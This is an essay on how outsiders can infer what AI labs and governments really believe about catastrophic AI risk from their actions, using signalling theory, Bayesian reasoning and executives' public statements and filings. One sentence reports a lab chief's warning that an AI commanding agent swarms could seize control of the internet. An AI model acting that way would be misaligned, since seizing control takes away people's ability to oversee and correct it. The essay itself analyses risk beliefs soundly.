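# Inferring what AI labs and governments believe about catastrophic risk from what they do

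## What labs and governments say about AI risk, and why others check it against conduct

In May 2023, several hundred scientists, executives and public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about artificial intelligence (AI) from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

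The heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. No leader of Meta signed. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or its generative AI partner, Hugging Face, and Fortune (2023) noted that Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI later that year, had not signed.

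People may be missing from the list for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called the fear of extinction "complete B.S.", so he was absent because he disagreed. Musk was probably absent for some reason other than disbelief. He had described AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat" as early as 2014, according to a company-by-company record of such remarks kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit critical of the AI race.

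All three chief executives went on building the technology. On the day of the warning, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted the oddity that many of the industry leaders who shared these fears were "furiously racing to build faster than their competitors". Three years later the race had not slowed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, said the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. Amodei was among the signatories. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported that in September 2026 he and Altman were again urging world leaders to act together.

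The executives may not have meant it. Or they may have meant it but expected someone more careless to build the same systems if they stopped, or thought the prospect of cures and wealth justified a small chance of extinction. The 2023 sentence doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was designed to be easy to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. The sentence sets no date and commits its signers to no action. It also gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at one in two.

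An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training the largest models, but few people at the leading companies signed it. Altman criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and he may have been right. Still, the executives mostly stayed away from a letter that would have halted their work, though they endorsed the later statement, which required nothing of them.

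### Four terms

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and labs are the companies that train them. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The 2023 sentence names only extinction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note that median expert forecasts of extinction often sit near 5%, but they use 15% for catastrophe in general, which includes permanent loss of control. A leader could therefore truthfully call extinction unlikely while putting the risk of catastrophe much higher.

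A lab or government's stated belief is what it says the risk is. Its revealed belief is the estimate of risk that would best explain what it does. A revealed belief has to be inferred, and often more than one estimate explains the conduct about equally well.

### Who needs to know, and why asking is not enough

Rival labs have an interest in checking each other's statements about risk against conduct. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that danger is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. If it is high, the leader holds back and only restraint is stable. In between, either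 outcome can be stable, and a firm's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Both firms in the model know the level of danger, which is the same for each. Real labs have only estimates, so each also has to guess its rival's estimate, and a lab that guesses wrong either races for no reason or holds back alone.

The kind of treaty a state can negotiate to limit AI depends partly on how strongly the other side believes AI is dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke argues that such strong belief in the danger led governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. He assumes that states negotiating over AI would take its dangers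 about as seriously, citing the 2023 statement as part of his justification.

That argument relies heavily on a 22-word statement whose signatories were mostly professors and company executives, very few of whom could have committed a government to anything. Roussel and colleagues rely on the same statement when they argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, making states more likely to see a moratorium as in their own interest. If the people who decide for states believe the risk is smaller than the signatories said, both papers are too optimistic.

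Regulators need to know how much care a lab would take if no one forced it to. Investors need to know whether a lab's managers would really shelve a profitable model, and whether the danger they describe could destroy the business.

Outsiders can't settle what a lab or government believes by asking, because it gains or loses by its answer. Some of the incentives favour exaggeration. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, treats the warnings as a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the firms already in the lead. The Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) connects that September's warnings with the coming American elections and the companies' plans to sell shares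 to the public. In the same report, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

Other incentives favour silence. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Hinton left Google that month so he could speak more freely. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Chinese government told the developer DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. Because there are incentives both to exaggerate and to stay silent, a listener cannot correct for them by discounting every warning. A motive to exaggerate also does not show that anyone did, since a chief executive who sincerely feared extinction would enjoy the same publicity.

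### Why disbelief and free-riding look alike

Suppose two states, A and B, can each pay 4 units for a safety programme. Each programme protects both states by lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them 1,000 units. Two programmes lower the chance twice as much as one.

State A has two possible versions. The doubting version thinks the danger is slight and that one programme would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit to A. The believing version thinks one programme would cut it by 0.3 points, which is worth 3 units. A's net gain or loss in each case is as follows.

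| What the states do | A doubts the danger | A believes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 |
| Only A pays | −3 | −1 |
| Only B pays | +1 | +3 |
| Both pay | −2 | +2 |

In both columns, A does better by keeping its money, whatever B does, so an observer sees no safety spending in A's budget in either case. The state that believes in the risk is free-riding, leaving others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. It would most like B to pay alone, so it also has a reason to sound less worried than it is, in the hope that B will stop waiting and act.

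In the last row, a deal under which both states pay leaves the doubting A 2 units worse off and the believing A 2 units better off. A diplomat therefore needs to know which A they are dealing with. The doubter needs evidence of the danger, such as demonstrations, shared test results, and the judgment of scientists it trusts. Until its estimate passes 0.2 points, it would lose from a treaty, so it will refuse to sign or sign and cheat. The believer already accepts the danger and needs assurance that B will pay too, which requires an agreement and some way of checking compliance.

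A would act alone only if its belief rose above 0.4 points, where its own benefit covers the whole cost. Between 0.2 and 0.4 points, it would welcome a deal but would not pay by itself. That range widens as more states benefit. With ten such states, a joint programme is worth having from 0.04 points, while acting alone still takes 0.4.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to companies as well as countries. A company bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so companies together spend too little on safety. They also allow for the exception above 0.4 points: a great power may have so much at stake that it pays for safety regardless of what others do. For companies, the shared loss need not be a physical disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that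 one careless developer could bring down the whole AI industry, and its competitors would bear most of the cost.

The same gap appears in decisions about whether to release a dangerous system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a leading developer with an imaginary planner who cares equally about the developer and its one rival. In the comparison, I is the cost of the investment, D is the loss each of them would suffer from ruin, and π is the chance that the release goes well. If the winner takes everything, the developer goes ahead once the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The planner counts the ruin of both, so it waits until the prize exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 90%, the thresholds are about 22 and 33. For a prize of 25, a developer with a sincere and perfectly accurate view of the danger to itself would still release the system,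 because the rest of the loss would fall on its rival.

Real restraint is usually a bigger sacrifice than a safety budget, since a state that slows down may also lose ground to a rival that does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says developers are tempted to continue because they keep the benefits of more capable AI while the risk of catastrophe is spread across humanity. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* said every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked for tools that would let all of them slow down together. The believing state in the table would ask for the same thing, but the request also suits a company that would rather carry on, since the company need not change anything until governments act. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that such tools would let countries be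 cautious without fear that an adversary would cut corners and exploit their caution.

The table's doubting column describes a view that some experts hold. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% also thought those risks were overstated. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of those were academics, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the heads of labs believe. The survey does show that some informed people sincerely doubt the risk, and an actor who spends nothing on safety may be one of them.

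### Whose belief?

Phrases like "the lab believes" and "State A believes" are shorthand, because people within one lab or government disagree. Hassabis has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, which owns Hassabis's lab, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out". Two xAI co-founders signed the 2023 statement, but Musk did not. Governments are divided too. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", while a federal agency tests some of the companies' models. When a researcher who had left Anthropic warned of extinction in September 2026, other scientists backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

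An organisation's apparent belief can also change without anyone changing their mind. No Meta leader signed the 2023 statement, but the company's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a vice president, Dawn Song, both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Song had already signed the 2023 statement as a professor at Berkeley, so part of Meta's shift came from hiring.

An action is evidence mainly of what the people with the authority to choose it believe. Google's total spending on computing is probably better evidence of Pichai's view of the danger than of Hassabis's, because Hassabis heads a subsidiary and does not set the parent company's budget.

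## How an action can reveal a belief

What the people in charge of a lab do is evidence of what they believe if holding the belief would have made them more likely to do it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the revision:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are the observer's odds before seeing the act, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the actor holds the belief, divided by its probability if the actor does not.

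Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's leaders seriously fear a catastrophe (all numbers here are invented). The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The leaders then sign a public warning. The observer expects believers to sign with probability 0.8 and doubters with probability 0.5, since signing is free and brings good publicity. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises the odds to about 0.69 and the probability to about 41%. Now suppose the leaders instead delay a profitable model for months at their own expense. The observer expects believers to do this with probability 0.3 and doubters with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6, which raises the probability from 30% to 72%.

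In this example, a delay is strong evidence of belief because doubters hardly ever delay anything. The absence of a delay lowers the estimate only from 30% to 24%, because most believers don't delay anything either. A refusal to sign lowers it to about 15%, so a missing signature can be stronger evidence than a signature. This holds only when the observer knows nothing else about the person. An observer who started at 90% because Musk's warnings go back to 2014 would still be at 78% after failing to find his name on the 2023 statement.

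If the leaders both sign and delay, the observer can multiply the two ratios and reach 80%, but only if each act would have been equally likely without the other. If one publicity campaign led to both acts, the second adds less evidence.

### When a precaution is worth its price

The probabilities in that example are guesses. An observer can discipline them by asking when a precaution would be worth buying. Let p be the actor's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, L the loss the actor itself would suffer, e the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and c its cost. An actor who compares costs with expected losses pays when

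p × e × L > c

or, put differently, when p is greater than c/(e × L). State A in the earlier example followed this rule when deciding whether to act alone.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost the lab $1 trillion. If the precaution removes 1% of the risk, it is worth buying only for a lab that puts the risk above 20%, so declining it implies an estimate below 20%. If the precaution removes 10% of the risk, that threshold falls to 2%. Buying a precaution implies an estimate above its threshold, so a lab that bought the more effective precaution and declined the less effective one at the same price would put the risk between 2% and 20%.

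These figures depend at least as much on e and L, which outsiders don't observe, as on what the lab does. In the next table, four invented labs all turn down a precaution that costs $2 billion.

| Lab | Its estimate of the risk (p) | Share it thinks the precaution removes (e) | Its own loss (L) | What the precaution is worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
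| B | 15% | 1% | $1 trillion | $1.5 billion |
| C | 15% | 10% | $100 billion | $1.5 billion |
| D | 15% | 10% | $1 trillion | $15 billion |

Lab A thinks the risk is low. Lab B thinks the risk is serious but doesn't believe the precaution would help, perhaps because it expects a rival to build the same system anyway. Lab C counts only the value of its own business as a potential loss. Lab D wants to pay for the precaution, but its investors won't release the money. An outsider who assumed that the precaution removes 10% of the risk and that every lab stands to lose $1 trillion would conclude that all four put the risk below 2%, which is true only of Lab A.

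An action alone is not enough to establish what an actor believes, because different combinations of beliefs, values and constraints can lead to the same action. This is the identification problem.

### Why even a perfect record of choices would not be enough

Decision theorists once hoped to infer beliefs from choices more precisely. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage set out consistency conditions under which a person's choices among gambles can be represented by one set of probabilities and one scale of values, called utilities. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry presumably thinks rain more likely. With enough such choices, an observer could work out the exact probability that person assigns to rain without asking them.

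The method assumes that $100 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a case where this assumption fails. A local expert on a country's politics is sure that a certain candidate will win the election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who copied her bets would back the loser. The economist Robert Aumann had described a similar case in letters to Savage, about a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one of Baccelli's versions, the man would give up all worldly concerns if she died. Under Savage's method, he would then appear to consider her death less likely than something impossible.

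Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a payoff depends on which state of the world comes about. The attractiveness of a bet depends on a probability multiplied by a utility, and an observer sees only the effect of the product. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a person who is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. Her indifference fits the natural reading, that she gives the event a probability of one half, but it also fits a probability of one third if she values the prize twice as much when the event happens, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Any other probability between zero and one, exclusive, also fits, given the right utilities, and further bets of this kind can't show which one she holds.

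Investments reveal very little about how likely an investor thinks extinction is, because money is useless if no one is alive to spend it. A founder who put the chance of extinction at 50% would have no financial reason to bet on it, and might keep a whole fortune in AI shares, just as a founder who put the chance at zero might. Both would care only about how the shares perform in futures where people survive.

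One remedy is to use more than actual choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) proposes a theory that recovers both probabilities and utilities, but it also requires information about what the person would prefer if the probabilities were different. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must go beyond choices in a similar way. Applying the 1983 theory to a lab would mean asking its leaders what they would do if they knew the risk was exactly 1%, but their answer would be another statement that they have reasons to slant.

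A second remedy suits labs better. Many decision theorists hold that choices can separate belief from value only if the chooser can influence the event. Baccelli disputes that influence is necessary but accepts that it is enough under certain assumptions. Unlike a gambler betting on rain, a lab can affect the risk from its own systems. Suppose a lab would pay up to $1 billion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That amount depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the lab, not on how likely it is, and implies that the lab's loss from a catastrophe, L, is $1 trillion. If the lab would also pay up to $5 billion to remove a tenth of whatever risk there is, its probability of catastrophe, p, must be 5%, because 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion is $5 billion. In practice, nobody offers labs these choices, and an observer seldom knows how much a lab thinks a given precaution would reduce the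 risk.

*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) finds the same problem outside AI, in insurance, legal judgments and medical decisions, and calls it "still open". *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) defines subjective probability without requiring that it be called the person's actual belief. The term "revealed belief" likewise does not imply that leaders held the probability inferred from their actions, since they may never have had a number in mind.

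### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still be informative, using a model in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver must act on the sender's report. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the report tends to be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

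In a simple version of their model, a lab knows the true risk, and a regulator initially considers every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. The lab wants the regulator to act as if the risk were 10 points higher than it is. The regulator cannot take exact figures at face value, because the lab would then add 10 points to each. The lab can credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 30%. If the lab says "below", the regulator acts as if the risk were 15%, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the regulator acts as if the risk were 65%. When the true risk is 30%, the lab wants the regulator to assume 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the lab gains nothing by lying whether the true risk is above or below 30%. If the lab wants the regulator to add only 5 points to the true risk, it can credibly distinguish three ranges of risk. If it wants the regulator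 to add 25 points or more, its words carry no information.

The sentence that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in 2023 was about as coarse as a message can be. By this reasoning, a government that suspected their motives could not have learned much more from a precise figure. Few real statements, though, have no consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosures, where a speaker can lie but incurs some penalty for it.

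A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for an actor without the belief to imitate. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which imagines an employer who can't see how productive applicants are. Some are worth 1 unit to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level y costs a less productive applicant y units and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who reached the bar would net 2 minus the bar, which is less than 1 if the bar is above 1. A more productive applicant would net 2 minus half the bar, which is more than 1 if the bar is below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in the example teaches nothing of use to the employer.

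The sorting depends on the difference between the two costs. If education cost everyone y/2, everyone would reach the bar and the employer would learn nothing. A lab that gives $2 billion to an art museum shows that it is rich. A lab that spends the same sum delaying a dangerous model may show more, because a lab that believes in the danger expects the delay to make disaster less likely, while a lab that doubts it expects no such benefit. Spence also noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. Similarly, an act may separate labs that expect AI to be powerful from labs that don't, without showing whether they think it is dangerous.

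*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from costly signals in companies' environmental claims. It counts a net-zero pledge as cheap talk and refitting industrial processes as a costly signal.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Political scientists took up the idea because governments, too, have reasons to bluff. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, usually by committing themselves in public so that voters will punish them if they back down. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s.

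Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this pair differs in two separate ways: whether the actor incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on the actor keeping its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

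| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
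| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, it can offset some of the cost | More interpretable models, work on AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied-hands signals well, but a sender bears sunk and instalment costs even if it keeps every promise.

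A bigger difficulty is that CSET examines how governments and companies can make their intentions credible, and an intention is not a belief about catastrophe. A defence ministry might build an expensive testing centre because it wants weapons that work. Making a model more interpretable, so that engineers can see how it reaches its answers, can also make it a better product. A lab that doubts the risk of catastrophe can therefore recover its spending through the same commercial return as a lab that believes in it. A licensing rule costs a government much less than it costs the companies that need the licences.

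The report's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promises of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. In the third, CSET treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product as an instalment cost, and as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. That reading is fair, and Anthropic did lose business. But a company that doubted the risks might also have waited if it was short of computing power or unsure that customers would pay. CSET cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

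Quek tested how people react to each kind of cost. In December 2017 he had 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and rate from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The cost of the country's signal was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, the average ratings at those three levels were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, and the fall between the first two could easily be chance. Tied hands and instalment costs also showed no clear rise between the first two levels. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level, with ratings of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95. The experiment measured what persuades ordinary people in a bare scenario, and they may be wrong to be persuaded. Still, it gives a lab little reason to expect a token sacrifice to convince anyone.

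An inexpensive act can still reveal a belief if only someone who held that belief would bother with it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to Quek, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The report was among the last that Khrushchev received before he decided to write to Kennedy proposing a settlement. Preparing hospitals cost very little compared with a naval blockade and had little bearing on who would win, but a government that was bluffing would have had less reason to do it.

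### Signals, indices and the people who read them

American officials might have prepared the hospitals for the Soviets to see. The political scientist Robert Jervis focused on this problem in 1970, distinguishing signals, which an actor can stage, from indices, which are hard to fake. Spence borrowed the distinction for the job market, where education is a signal and age is an index because applicants can't change it. For a lab, a speech is a signal, and a private memo is closer to an index if the executive who wrote it expected no outsider to read it. An index can also become a signal. Once lab leaders know that outsiders count safety staff, they have a reason to give more people safety titles.

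Real observers may not draw these distinctions. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. The theory of costly signals predicts that the leaders would ignore assurances and watch for costly actions.

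Leaders often relied on words and personal impressions rather than on actions that required sacrifice. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues relied on Hitler's private assurances and on their impressions of him in person, including his tone of voice and mood. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet intentions. Actions that required sacrifice did sometimes change leaders' minds, and the invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's beliefs. But Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought after the invasion that the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic, and Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was not reassured by Gorbachev's concessions, despite the sacrifices they involved. Leaders rarely agreed on which actions were credible signals, and they tended to see what they already expected.

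The intelligence services, by contrast, inferred intentions from the number of weapons, because they knew how to count weapons. Yarhi-Milo noticed that American estimates were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the observers judged correctly, and all three of her cases concern democracies judging dictatorships. Even so, people judging AI labs could plausibly have both habits. A minister who decides over dinner that a chief executive is sincere is reasoning as Chamberlain did. An analyst who infers a lab's attitude to danger from its stock of chips is reasoning like the intelligence services, and risks the same circular reasoning if the estimate of the stock depends on a guess about how reckless the lab is. A lab that makes a real sacrifice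 also can't assume that anyone will interpret the sacrifice correctly.

### Tests for a signal

To avoid these habits, an observer can ask the same questions about every action and use the answers to estimate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

The first step in judging whether an action reveals a belief in catastrophic risk is to estimate what someone who doubted the risk would lose by taking it, after subtracting any gain in sales, recruitment or goodwill. Spending a large sum is not enough to show belief. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It warns that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today might seem trivial later. The warning also applies to labs, because a lab that expects its models to earn trillions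 can afford a $2 billion gesture whatever it thinks of the danger.

The next step is to look for rival explanations, meaning other reasons a doubter would have done the same thing. The lab in the opening example might have delayed its model during a chip shortage, when believers would have delayed with probability 0.6 and doubters with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 6 to 1.2, and the delay would raise the estimate from 30% to only 34%. The lost revenue could be the same with or without the shortage, so cost alone is a poor guide to belief.

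To infer a belief from an action, outsiders have to be able to confirm that the action took place and what the actor gave up by taking it. Labs and governments often have good privacy or security reasons not to let them. It also matters whether the actor expected to be observed. Someone who believes a risk is serious and someone who doubts it may act alike in front of a regulator but differently in a meeting they expect to stay private, so conduct revealed unexpectedly, through a lawsuit or a leak, deserves extra weight.

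An action is weaker evidence of belief if it is easy to reverse. If the lab can quietly call off its delay after a month, a doubter risks little by announcing one. Raising the doubter's probability of announcing a delay from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.5, which leaves the observer 39% confident, instead of 72%, that the lab believes in the risk. Patell and Guest also point out that a government's aims can shift when new officials arrive, or when the same officials come within reach of overwhelming power, so a signal that was credible when sent may not stay credible. Similarly, a new chief executive can cancel a predecessor's safety programme. A contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a release is harder to escape, so a doubter would be much more reluctant to sign one.

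## What public statements and stock-market filings are worth as evidence

Most statements about AI risk do badly on these tests because someone who doubted the risk could make them and lose very little. The table ranks six kinds of statement from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Kind of statement | What an insincere speaker risks | How a doubter could still make it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Almost nothing | The wording suits many different views |
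| Interview | Embarrassment, if someone finds a contradiction | Nobody can check a guess about the future |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for a knowing lie | By answering vaguely |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors | By reporting that other people are worried |
| Private message that later became public | The recipient's trust | By telling the recipient what he wants to hear |
| Words from before the speaker had money at stake | Little, but also little to gain by pretending | By sharing the fashion of a social circle |

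The order is rough because it depends on what the statement is about. Lying about a past event under oath or in a securities filing is dangerous, but misstating one's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much safer because nobody can look up the true figure.

Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 shows how little sworn evidence can reveal about what a witness believes. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a line Altman wrote in 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world. Someone who feared either extinction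 or a wave of fraud could truthfully have said that.

Private messages are also written for an audience. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It shows that Altman was arguing that someone would build the technology anyway before he had a lab to defend. But he was writing to a very rich man who had publicly called AI an existential threat, and the two co-founded OpenAI that December. Someone who doubted the argument but wanted Musk's backing might have sent much the same email.

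As evidence, office conversation falls somewhere between an interview and a private message. Roose spent time at Anthropic in 2023 and wrote that "dread was a dominant theme", in a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He felt like a restaurant critic whose hosts wanted to talk only about food poisoning. The staff knew he was a reporter, so they may have been performing, but many of them would have had to keep up the act.

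### What the leaders have said over time

Amodei's record begins in October 2013, when he was a researcher at Stanford and took part in a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Anthropic did not exist for another eight years, so he had no stake in it to promote. The discussion is good evidence that the subject interested him, but not that he held any particular estimate of the risk, since a sceptic might have taken part to argue the other side.

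In a 2023 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this as his probability that AI destroys humanity. But Amodei was also counting misuse of AI by people and states, and conflict between them, so the figure is closer to an estimate of catastrophic risk than of extinction. In September 2025 he said 25%, which is within his earlier range even though the technology had changed enormously. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or he may have been repeating a ready answer instead of updating his estimate.

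A dated forecast exposes the speaker to more embarrassment than an undated one. In September 2026, Amodei warned that an AI able to command a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet could be six to twelve months away (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Because he said "could", he can still defend the forecast if no such AI appears, but by late 2027 people will at least be able to ask whether anything of the kind was possible.

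Altman's tone has changed more. The line Blumenthal read out dates from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding. In January 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In June 2025 his essay *The Gentle Singularity* described the approach to superintelligence as less strange than one might have expected, and in September 2026 he was again urging world leaders to act. He may have changed his mind twice, but the mild essay also appeared a few months after an American administration with little patience for talk of AI safety took office. His words from 2015 are probably the best evidence of the four, although they are also the oldest.

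Other leaders commit to less. Hassabis has declined to give a probability, saying only that it is not zero, which hardly anyone would dispute. Musk has said 10% or 20%.

Executives who dismiss the danger have interests as well. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, wrote in 2023 that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. LeCun dismissed the fear of extinction while he worked for Meta, and strict safety rules might have stopped Meta from giving its models away, as it was then doing. He has since left Meta and still rejects the fear, so loyalty to an employer doesn't explain his view. By the same standard, Hinton's warnings became more credible when he left Google.

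### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and made the prospectus public on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, by Ortutay's count.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how dangerous the company believes AI to be. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the risk sections of several technology companies and found 69,800 words in Anthropic's against 15,600 in Meta's. But Meta went public in 2012, and the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't known for posing catastrophic risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University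 of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff, dealing with regulators and paying for computing power.

The sentence about extinction is more interesting because it reports a concern without saying whether Anthropic's directors share it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. It says concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gives no probability or date.

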